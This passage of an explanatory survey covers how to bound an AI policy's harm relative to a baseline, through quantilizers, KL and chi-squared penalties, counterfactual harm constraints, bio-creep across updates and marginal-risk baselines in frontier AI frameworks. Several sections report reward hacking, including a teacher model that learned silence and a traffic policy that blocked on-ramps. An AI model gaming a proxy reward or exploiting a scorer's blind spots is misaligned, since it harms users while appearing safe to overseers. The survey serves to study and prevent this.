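If the scorer makes the same average error on both policies, the bracketed term is zero and the true limit equals the intended one. A cost model's arbitrary zero point cancels for the same reason. This holds even if the zero point differs between prompts, as long as both policies answer the same prompts, because each offset then shifts both averages equally.

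One of Han's experiments comes close to testing this. For the refusal rate, the open scorer's error stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout training. An additive limit set 8 points above the scored rate of 18% would be 26%, which corresponds to a true limit of 10%. Han trained a model with a refusal limit of 26% on the original scores, as an example of a repair a developer might make by hand. The refusal multiplier returned to zero, as the algebra predicts. Harm fell from 12.7% under the original limit to 9.5%, compared with 7.1% when both scores were corrected. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the harm score, which this repair did not correct.

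The error does not fully cancel when the limit is a percentage. If the scorer adds a constant $b$ to every cost, a slack of $\alpha$ gives a true limit of $(1+\alpha)\,C(\pi_b) + \alpha b$, which leaves an error of $\alpha b$. With a preference-trained cost model, a percentage has no meaning, because adding a constant to every cost describes the same harm equally well. If the baseline's cost is −3.5, 110% of it is −3.85, which is stricter than the baseline. If 5 is added to every cost, the baseline's cost becomes 1.5 and 110% of it is 1.65, which is looser. A limit relative to a cost model therefore has to be additive.

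Comparing whole distributions is also less robust than comparing averages. Adding the same constant to every cost has no effect, but adding a different offset for each prompt can change the result. Suppose the reference model's answers to prompts A and B both cost 0, and the new model's cost −4 and +4. Then $G$ is 2. Adding 2 to all costs for prompt A and subtracting 2 from those for prompt B preserves every comparison between answers to the same prompt. But each model now has one answer at −2 and one at +2, so the distributions are identical and $G$ is 0. Whether a model passes the dominance test can therefore depend on offsets that the human comparisons do not determine.

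The more serious problem is that the scorer's error can change as the policy changes. In Han's experiments, the same open scorer understated harm by 24 points early in training but by only 2 points on average over the whole run. If a baseline helps with 40% of harmful requests and the scorer understates that by 24 points, its scored rate is 16%. With zero slack, the limit is then 16%, so a new policy that is scored accurately could help with at most 16% of harmful requests, although the developer meant to allow 40%.

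The error can also shift in the dangerous direction. If the scorer is accurate for the baseline but understates the new policy's harm by 5 points, the new policy can cause 5 points more harm than intended and still pass. Training makes this more likely because it rewards low harm scores, including those given to answers whose harm the scorer misses. Checking the scorer on the baseline alone would not reveal the problem. Han therefore takes the labelled answers from throughout a training run, so that they include the kinds the policy gives later on.

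## What can a baseline guarantee when the harm cannot be measured?

Every limit so far needs a number for harm, from a log or a learned cost model. Some harms have no such number, because nobody has thought of them or they are too rare to appear in any log. A developer can still limit them indirectly by keeping the new policy close to the baseline. If the baseline hardly ever does something, a policy that behaves almost the same way should hardly ever do it either. The strength of this guarantee depends on how the developer measures closeness.

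### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simple version, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions the baseline might take by their estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$, it follows the baseline. As $q$ shrinks, it comes closer to always taking the highest-ranked action.

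The bound on harm takes two lines to prove. Within the top fraction, the quantilizer $\pi_q$ divides the baseline's probabilities by $q$ so that they add up to 1, and it gives all other actions zero (an action on the boundary gets whatever is left). So for every action $a$,

$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_b(a)}{q}.$$

Multiplying both sides by any cost $c(a) \ge 0$ and adding up over all actions gives

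$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[c].$$

The proof assumes only that the cost is never negative, so the bound covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has listed. Suppose one in a million of the reminder assistant's baseline messages causes a disaster, such as revealing a user's illness to an employer. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes that disaster at most once in 10,000 messages on average.

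This is a proportional limit with a slack of $1/q - 1$, or 9,900% when $q = 0.01$. A 10% slack would require $q = 0.91$, which lets the agent avoid only the lowest-ranked 9% of the baseline's actions. The harm reaches the bound only if all the disastrous messages rank in the top 1%. That is possible, since a message can rank highly because the utility estimate omits its harm.

No policy with the same guarantee has a higher estimated utility than a quantilizer. A policy that took some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the baseline would break the bound for a cost that counts only that action. The best policy within the bound therefore takes the actions with the highest estimated utility $1/q$ times as often as the baseline does, which makes it a quantilizer.

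### Where the bound stops helping

The bound is useless for common harms. If the baseline causes a disaster once in 100 actions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a bound of 100% on the probability of disaster. For the assistant's 2.0 unwanted interruptions a week, the bound is 200 a week. A measured harm budget works much better for such harms.

The bound also ignores unmeasured benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer can lose these benefits while still meeting the bound. Suppose half of the baseline's actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half have a hidden harm of 10, so they cancel out on average. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ might choose only from the harmful half and lose 10 on average. Its harm is twice the baseline's, which the bound allows, but it has lost the benefits that made the baseline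 acceptable. Carey proves that if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the baseline has any guarantee.

Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. Suppose an agent picks six digits one at a time, and one sequence opens a safe. The baseline picks digits at random, so it opens the safe once in a million attempts on average. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks the highest-ranked of the ten digits every time. If those digits form the code, it always opens the safe, even though it never picks any digit more than ten times as often as the baseline. Over $T$ separate decisions, expected harm can grow to $(1/q)^T$ times the baseline's.

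Ranking whole six-digit sequences instead would keep the chance below 1 in 100,000, but over long tasks this leaves the agent little freedom. To keep the overall factor at 100 over 100 separate decisions, the agent would need $q \approx 0.955$ for each decision, so it could discard only about 4.5% of the baseline's options each time.

If each step's harm adds to the total, the factor stays at $1/q$, but the total still grows with the number of decisions. An agent at the limit of one disaster in 10,000 messages has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster over that many messages, compared with 1% for the baseline. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequential problems, assuming that harm adds up in this way, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy.

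Carey also tested quantilizers in three games where the stated reward differed from the real goal. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. Agents trained to maximise the stated reward did badly at the real goal in all three games, and quantilizers did better. Quantilizers did substantially better than plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game, with $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best human runs, so they only approximated the policy in the proof.

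### Other ways to measure closeness

A quantilizer limits the ratio $\pi(a)/\pi_b(a)$ for every single action. Other measures of distance look at averages:

- Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event.
- KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_b)$ over the new policy's actions. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.
- Chi-squared divergence is the average of $\pi/\pi_b$ over the new policy's actions, minus 1.

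A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ is at a distance of 0.99, 4.6 nats and 99 from the baseline on these three scales. For a baseline with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the table shows how likely a disaster could become if the developer allowed any policy within the same distance.

| Limit | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Ratio of at most 100 for every action | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1.0% |
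| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Total variation of at most 0.99 | 99% |

The KL figure comes from treating "disaster" and "no disaster" as the only two outcomes. If $p$ is the baseline's chance of disaster and $P$ the new policy's, then $P$ must satisfy

$$P\log\frac{P}{p} + (1-P)\log\frac{1-P}{1-p} \le 4.6 .$$

A 38% chance is 380,000 times the baseline's, but KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio, which is only about 13. Guaranteeing the quantilizer's figure of 0.01% would require a KL limit of about 0.00036 nats, which would barely let the policy change.

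### What a KL penalty does and does not limit

KL divergence matters most in practice because language-model training commonly includes a penalty on it, as in Safe RLHF. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain that its main attraction is that any policy that might do something the baseline never does has infinite KL divergence from the baseline. A limit on total variation can permit such actions. They prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that best maximise the stated reward, which are the ones a designer with a flawed reward wants to avoid.

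In language-model training, the baseline is a model that learned to imitate people, and a policy can stay close to this imitator without staying close to the people. Suppose the people never do X, but the imitator does X once in 1,000 times because its training did not rule X out. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL divergence from the people. A quantilizer that samples from an imitator has the same problem, because its harm is bounded by a multiple of the imitator's harm, not the people's.

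Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can exploit an imitator's uncertainty about how people would behave. In a situation unlike anything in its data, an ideal imitator gives some weight to many kinds of behaviour, including simple rules such as "from now on, maximise the reward". If adding such a rule takes $\Delta$ extra bits of program, the rule gets a weight of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. Switching to the rule then adds only roughly $\Delta$ bits to the agent's total KL divergence from the imitator, however long the agent follows it. More training data hardly helps, because simple events without precedent keep occurring.

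The proof is about an idealised predictor that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model. They trained Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. A second copy played the student, and the teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

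With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, after which silence was the likely continuation. With 10 nats, the teacher said nothing only part of the time. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons, and to those of the 10-nat agents in 85%.

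A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the baseline does it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an agent can amplify odd, simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out, but it does not show that the behaviour would be catastrophic. When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the total budget, silence was at least as frequent even though the KL divergence per word was lower, so a limit per word can be misleading.

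The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. If the set contains the true model, the imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the trusted people's, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people. When the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. SPIBB is similarly cautious because it copies the baseline where data are thin. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation to the pessimistic imitator for a large language model.

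### Chi-squared divergence and correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers a designer who does not know the true reward $R$ and has only a proxy reward $\tilde R$ that leaves something out. The proxy is called $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ across the situations and actions that the baseline produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the real goal is short journeys. The two are normally correlated, but a policy trained on speed made self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

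Their bound compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ gives the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action, with less weight on the distant future. If $J$ and $\tilde J$ are the average true and proxy rewards, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the baseline, then

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_b)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi) - \tilde J(\pi_b)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_b})}\right).$$

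The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder, which has variance $1-r^2$ under the baseline. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits how much a policy can gain from the remainder at a given chi-squared distance from the baseline.

Suppose $r = 0.8$ and a new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If the policy's chi-squared divergence from the baseline is 2.25, true reward rises by at least $(1 - 0.6 \times 1.5)/0.8 = 0.125$ standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the baseline. Training therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty on the square root of the divergence. The bound is zero for the baseline, so a developer can always avoid reward hacking by keeping the baseline.

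Comparing occupancy measures matters because small changes in each action can add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the baseline each time pushed blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee the true reward in general. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalties on action probabilities and on occupancy measures are the same.

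They tested the penalties in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The chi-squared column uses occupancy over states and actions.

| Environment | Baseline | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
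| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the baseline. A KL penalty on actions prevented most of this damage but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks. A chi-squared penalty did better in all five tasks, though for the chatbot the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on state occupancy alone did better still, reaching −10.24.

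The table reports each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who cannot measure true reward cannot choose the strength this way. In theory, the right strength depends on $r$, but estimates of $r$ from ordinary data can be badly wrong when the harm missing from the proxy is rare. Suppose the proxy is perfect except that it misses a disaster that lowers true reward by 1,000 standard deviations and happens at random once in a million steps. The true correlation is then about 0.71. A sample of 10,000 baseline steps has a 99% chance of containing no disaster. If it contains none, the measured correlation is 1 and the formula gives a penalty of zero.

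Like the basic version of SPIBB, the bound protects only the total, so other gains can offset extra harm.

### Tests on language models

A KL penalty is weaker than a KL limit because a policy can still move far from the baseline if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per word and found that it no longer restrained the agent once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy. A stronger penalty stopped the agent from learning anything, so they switched to a strict KL limit.

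*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar failure. In its experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on scores from another language model, and a stronger model then judged the answers. KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all led to about the same reward hacking as no penalty. A much larger weight might have worked, but these results give no reason to expect a KL penalty of the usual size to contain a harm that the scorer misses.

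Theory predicts part of this pattern. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that true reward gets further from the ideal as the proxy's error grows and the KL penalty shrinks. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes KL as not robust enough and cites work in which a mixture that includes chi-squared divergence reduced the problem.

Best-of-$N$ sampling returns the highest-scoring of $N$ answers from the reference model. The returned answer is one of $N$ draws, so its expected harm is at most $N$ times the reference model's, whatever the harm is. This limit loosens as $N$ grows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that on some problems the loss from errors in the scoring model grows with $\sqrt{N}$. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell.

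Their alternative uses a chi-squared penalty. It discards answers that score below a cutoff and chooses among the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. On the GSM8K maths test, its accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The rule also limits how much more likely any answer can become. With scores between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 10, while a KL penalty of the same weight allows up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Because the limit applies to every answer, the chi-squared rule bounds unmeasured harm much as a quantilizer does. However, the GSM8K test measured only accuracy, not rare harms.

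### Trusting the baseline

All these methods assume that the baseline's harm, including rare harm, would still be tolerable if multiplied by some factor. For a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ to stay below one disaster in 10,000 actions, the baseline has to stay below one in a million. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3 million logged actions without a disaster. If nobody can recognise the harm in a log, no amount of data is enough, and the developer needs other reasons to trust the baseline.

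Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, weaken this assumption by using several baselines. They have in mind harms that inspection cannot detect, such as a secret message hidden in an image. Given $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are safe, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one model at random and have it generate an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $k$ models would give this answer.
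3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest figures divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If the answer fails, try again, up to $R$ times, and then give no answer.

The algorithm rarely returns an answer that only one model is likely to give. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful answer is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. If that average is one in a million and $R = 10$, the chance is at most one in 100,000. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so risk can still build up over repeated use. The algorithm also doesn't filter out a harm that all the models share, and even harmless language models may agree so rarely that the algorithm often gives no answer.

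A new policy can stay close to a baseline without repeating its harm. If 10% of a model's answers are harmful, a policy that avoids only those answers has a KL divergence of only 0.105 nats from the baseline. But nothing steers training toward that policy unless someone can identify the harm. Even then, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a model near the optimum of a KL-penalised reward has to give up some of that reward to make bad outputs less likely.

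The number of decisions also affects whether the baseline's harm is tolerable. A human assistant who sends 50 messages a day and causes a disaster once in a million messages would take about 55 years, on average, to cause one. Software with the same disaster rate that sends a million messages a day would cause one every day on average, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could cause up to 100 a day.

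## Which policy should serve as the baseline, and should it change over time?

A rule such as "at most 10% worse than the baseline" can be strict or lenient, depending on the baseline. Most methods so far compare a new policy with the system already in use. A developer could instead compare it with a person doing the same job, with doing nothing, or with a simple fallback controller that takes over in emergencies.

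Suppose a human assistant would cause 1.2 unwanted interruptions per user per week, and the developer's fallback, the cautious rule from the earlier example, causes 0.6. The table shows the limit each baseline gives with 10% slack and how many tasks users could finish within that limit.

| Baseline | Its interruptions per week | Limit with 10% slack | Tasks finished at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
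| Deployed assistant | 2.0 | 2.2 | 12.0 |
| Human assistant | 1.2 | 1.32 | 10.9 |
| Cautious fallback | 0.6 | 0.66 | 10.1 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

Every row uses the same slack, so the choice of baseline matters far more here than whether the slack is 5% or 15%.

Silence gives the strictest limit because an assistant that sends nothing interrupts nobody. In other settings, inaction is the most harmful option. A car that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash, and a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin will die. Compared with doing nothing, almost any driver or dosing rule looks safe. "Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. For the assistant it means silence, but for the developer it means leaving the old assistant running, with its 2.0 interruptions a week.

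### The average driver and the careful driver

Regulators of automated driving have gone furthest in writing a human baseline into rules. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wrote in 2017 that authorities should license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called "a positive balance of risks". The commission treated this as a minimum, since its stated aim was to reduce harm to zero.

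The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses "careful and competent human drivers" as a baseline. It requires ministers to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as those drivers. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

These standards differ because crash statistics include people who drive drunk, tired or too fast. In an invented example, careful drivers cover 90% of miles and have 1 crash per million miles, while reckless or impaired drivers cover the other 10% and have 11 per million. The average is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 11 = 2$ crashes per million miles. An automated car with 1.5 crashes per million miles crashes 25% less often than the average driver and 50% more often than the careful one.

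Whether that car makes the roads safer depends on whose driving it replaces. It adds half a crash for every million miles it takes over from careful drivers and prevents 9.5 for every million it takes over from reckless ones. If mostly careful people buy it, it could increase crashes even though it is safer than the average driver. The UK Act's second condition covers this case because it compares the roads with and without the vehicles, rather than one driver with another.

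Official statistics do not separate out careful and competent drivers, so regulators cannot look up their crash rate and have to describe such a driver instead. UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied since 2021 to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires these systems not to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Its guidance on what counts as preventable includes a model of how a competent driver reacts when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before the brakes come on.

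This baseline contains an absolute judgement, because someone had to decide that 0.75 seconds is careful enough. Its advantage is that it stays fixed, while average human driving changes with phones, speed cameras and drink-driving laws. If automated cars come to do most of the driving, new data on the average human driver will also run out. The next section covers surveys of how much safer than human drivers the public wants automated cars to be.

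### Harm beyond what a fallback would have caused

The UN model driver is used to judge whether a competent driver would have avoided a particular collision. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) turns a comparison of this kind into a training constraint, because a vehicle in training sometimes starts, or ends up, in a state where a collision is unavoidable. If the constraint allows no collisions, no policy can satisfy it, and the Lagrange multiplier grows without bound and destabilises learning.

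Vaskov and colleagues' method needs a default policy $\mu$ that the agent could switch to at any moment, such as braking as hard as possible. They argue that setting the limit at the default's average violation, as most relative limits in earlier sections do, will not give a safe result, even though some policy can always meet that limit.

Suppose a vehicle starts from 100 situations, and in 20 of them the default policy, hard braking, still ends in a crash of severity 10. The default's total harm is 200, which sets the budget. A learned policy that halves the severity of those 20 crashes uses only 100, so it can cause ten new crashes of severity 10 in situations where braking would have prevented them and stay within the budget. Applying the limit to the worst few percent of outcomes does not fix this, because the same trade can happen among those outcomes.

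The remedy is to make the comparison in each state, with the same luck. Let $G_\pi(s)$ be the worst violation that occurs after state $s$ if the agent follows the learned policy (later violations count for less), and let $G_\mu(s)$ be the worst violation if the agent switches to the default in $s$ and meets the same random events, such as the same patch of ice. In slightly simplified notation, the counterfactual harm at $s$ is

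$$H(s) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(G_\pi(s) - (G_\mu(s))_+\bigr)_+\Bigr],$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ again replaces negative values with zero. The constraint requires this to be zero in every state the agent visits. If braking would have led to a crash of severity 10 and the agent's crash has severity 8, the harm is zero. If the agent's crash has severity 13, the harm is 3, and if braking would have prevented the crash, the harm is the full 13.

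The outer brackets prevent a good outcome in one case from offsetting a bad outcome in another. Suppose the road is icy half the time. Braking causes a crash of severity 10 on ice and none on a dry road, while swerving causes a crash of severity 10 on a dry road and none on ice. Both have an expected severity of 5, so swerving would pass a comparison of expected outcomes in that state. But swerving has a counterfactual harm of 5, because half the time the road is dry and it causes a crash that braking would have avoided.

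The agent also cannot get around the constraint by first driving into a state where harm is unavoidable, because the constraint applies in every state along the way, including the last one where braking would still have prevented the harm.

Vaskov and colleagues tested the constraint in two simulations. In one, a rover drove through a U-shaped corridor on ground with uncertain grip, and its default was to brake while steering towards the centre. In the other, a lorry had to park its trailer, and its default was to brake without moving the steering wheel. They evaluated each trained policy from 20,000 random starts. The default could not avoid a violation from half of the rover's starts and 22% of the lorry's.

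The first figure in each table cell is the share of starts where the learned policy had a violation, out of those the default handled safely. The second is the probability of any counterfactual harm.

| Constraint used in training | Rover | Lorry |
|---|---|---|
| No default policy, starts chosen to be safe | 4% / 5% | 6% / 16% |
| Default's average violation as the limit | 4% / 6% | 20% / 23% |
| Expected outcomes compared in each state | 3% / 5% | 8% / 14% |
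| Counterfactual harm, by severity | 4% / 5% | 6% / 11% |
| Counterfactual harm, by probability | 1% / 2% | 7% / 17% |

(Vaskov and colleagues trained several policies without a default. The first row shows the one with the lowest probability of harm.)

The average limit failed badly for the lorry, whose policy met the limit but still collided in a fifth of the starts from which plain braking would have been safe. The harm constraint gave the best results in both tasks, but a different version of it did better in each, and neither version got close to the required zero for the lorry. The constraint did not reduce performance here, since the best harm-constrained policy in each task reached its goal at least as often as every other policy.

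In these experiments, the simulator could replay each moment under the default policy with the same random events. Real systems can't be replayed this way. On an icy road, for example, the developer would have to infer how the car would have moved if it had braked, using a model that may be wrong.

Under the same constraint, a better fallback also gives a stronger guarantee. The lorry's default brakes but never steers, so a policy that hits an obstacle it could easily have steered around causes no harm by this measure if the lorry would have hit it just as hard while braking.

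### What happens when the baseline moves

So far the baseline has stayed fixed while one new policy replaced it. Developers update their systems repeatedly, and the natural habit is to compare each version with the one now running. If every update may cause 10% more harm than the last, and every update uses its full allowance, harm after $n$ updates is

$$C_n = (1+\alpha)^n\, C_0 .$$

For the reminder assistant this gives:

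| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per week | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.42 | 2.66 | 2.93 | 3.22 | 3.54 | 3.90 | 4.29 |

After eight updates, the assistant interrupts people more than twice as often as it did at the start, although every version passed its test. An additive slack of 0.2 slows this growth because harm then rises linearly, reaching 3.6.

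The 4.29 interruptions are a worst case, because harm rises only while more harm brings more reward. If no policy gains reward by exceeding the 3.0 interruptions of the pushy rule from the first section, harm stops rising there, at the fifth update. Until then, the developer cannot assume that an update will leave any of the allowance unused.

Setting the slack to zero removes the compounding, but the tests can still approve a worse policy by mistake. Suppose each update has to pass a safe policy improvement test with $\delta = 0.05$. Over eight updates, the chance of at least one wrong approval can be as high as $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%, if the errors are independent. Each wrongly approved policy then becomes the baseline for the next comparison.

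Guarantees based on closeness to the baseline weaken each time the baseline is updated. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ at most doubles the baseline's harm. If the developer uses each quantilizer as the next baseline, the bound after eight rounds is 256 times the original baseline's harm.

### Bio-creep

Medical statisticians call this problem in drug trials bio-creep. When a good treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so a trial compares the new drug with the existing one. A non-inferiority trial has to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set margin. A small loss of effectiveness is acceptable because the new drug may be cheaper or have milder side effects. But if each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, these losses can add up until the latest drug works no better than a placebo.

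The loss from an approved drug is usually smaller than the margin, because the trial has to rule out a loss as large as the margin with confidence. If the margin is 5 percentage points in the cure rate and the trial's estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, a drug that is really 5 points worse passes only 2.5% of the time, while a drug that is 2 points worse passes about half the time. If ten drugs are tested in turn, each 2 points worse than the standard at the time, about five will be correctly approved under the trial's rules, and the cure rate will fall by about 10 points.

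Software makes the cycle much faster. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that makers of medical machine-learning software could agree in advance on a plan for future changes. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), the plan would describe the types of changes and how the maker would check that the device stays safe and effective. The plan could include automatic approval of updates based only on their measured performance.

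Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether automatic approval would lead to bio-creep. They treated the stream of proposed updates as a series of statistical tests and compared two kinds of approval policy in simulations. The simple policies a regulator might first think of had no guaranteed error rate. Across the whole series of updates, aACP-BAC limits the number of bad approvals and aACP-BABR limits the proportion of them.

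Bio-creep occurred regularly under the simple policies. The two policies with guarantees controlled it and still approved most of the useful updates. This matters for harm budgets because a developer who tests each version against the last at the usual confidence level is following something close to the simple policies.

According to the 2020 follow-up, the guarantee holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Hospital data will often not meet this condition, because patients, equipment and treatments change over the years. A classifier can therefore get worse even without an update. The follow-up also allows for makers who use past decisions to adjust what they propose, as a company would once it knows which kinds of update pass.

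### Three ways to stop the drift

The simplest remedy is to keep the original baseline. The same limit of 2.2 then applies to every version of the assistant, so harm cannot gradually rise above it. But the original measurement goes out of date. If people have since become less patient with their phones, the old policy might cause 2.6 interruptions a week today, and a new version at 2.4 would fail the test despite being less disruptive. The developer can fix this by leaving the old policy running for a small group of users, but those users miss every improvement.

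A fixed baseline also fails to keep improvements. If the fourth version brings interruptions down to 1.0, the fifth may return to 2.2.

Comparing each update with the best version so far solves this. After the fourth version, the limit becomes 1.1 and never rises again. But the developer only has estimates of each version's harm, and the lowest estimate is usually too low. Suppose eight versions all truly cause 2.0 interruptions, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.2. The lowest of the eight estimates will be about 1.72 on average. With 10% slack, the limit is then 1.89, and all eight versions exceed it. Choosing the best version by harm alone causes a worse problem, because a version that once sent no reminders for a week would set the limit to zero forever. The comparison should therefore include only versions that also did their job well enough to stay in use.

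A third option is to compare each version with the one before it, but set one harm allowance for the whole series of updates. If eight updates may together add 10% to harm, each may add about 1.2%, since $1.012^8 \approx 1.10$. The developer can still test old and new versions side by side on current users, which avoids out-of-date measurements. But the smaller allowances require more data, because the sample a test needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect. Detecting a 1.2% difference takes about 70 times as much data as detecting a 10% difference. The developer can divide the allowed risk of error among the tests in a similar way. Keeping the total risk at 5% over eight updates would mean using $\delta = 0.05/8$, or about 0.6%, for each test.

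The table compares the rules. The last column shows the case where one version has reduced interruptions to 1.0 and improvements do not add to the shared allowance.

| Rule | Limit for the first update | Highest limit for the eighth | Limit just after a version that reached 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous version | 2.20 | 4.29 | 1.10 |
| Compare with the original | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
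| Compare with the best so far | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Share 10% across eight updates | 2.02 | 2.20 | 1.01 |

Resetting the baseline to the previous version tightens the limit when the agent improves, but it fails because it also loosens the limit when the agent gets worse. Using the best version so far as the baseline prevents that loosening while still tightening the limit after improvements.

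### Marginal risk in frontier AI

The companies that build the most capable AI models face the same choice, but the possible harms are much larger. Most have published safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test models for and the safeguards a model needs before release. Many of these frameworks use marginal risk, which is the risk with the model minus the risk under some baseline.

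In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider it generally sensible to measure risk against a baseline, because absolute risk is hard to estimate for catastrophes that have never happened and a comparison is easier. They list several baselines in use: what humans can do, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They focus on competitors because at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025 referred to competitors, some only implicitly.

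This is unusual in other industries. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art, a relative limit that allows no increase in risk. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a rival has had more deaths.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it moves with every release. The arithmetic is then the same as for the reminder assistant. Suppose a novice's chance of producing a biological weapon is 1 in 10,000 without AI, and each new model raises it by 10% over the best model available. After eight releases the chance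 is 2.1 in 10,000, which is 114% above the pre-AI baseline, although each release added only 10% to the post-AI baseline. The abstract describes this danger, in which each model appears "incrementally safe" while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

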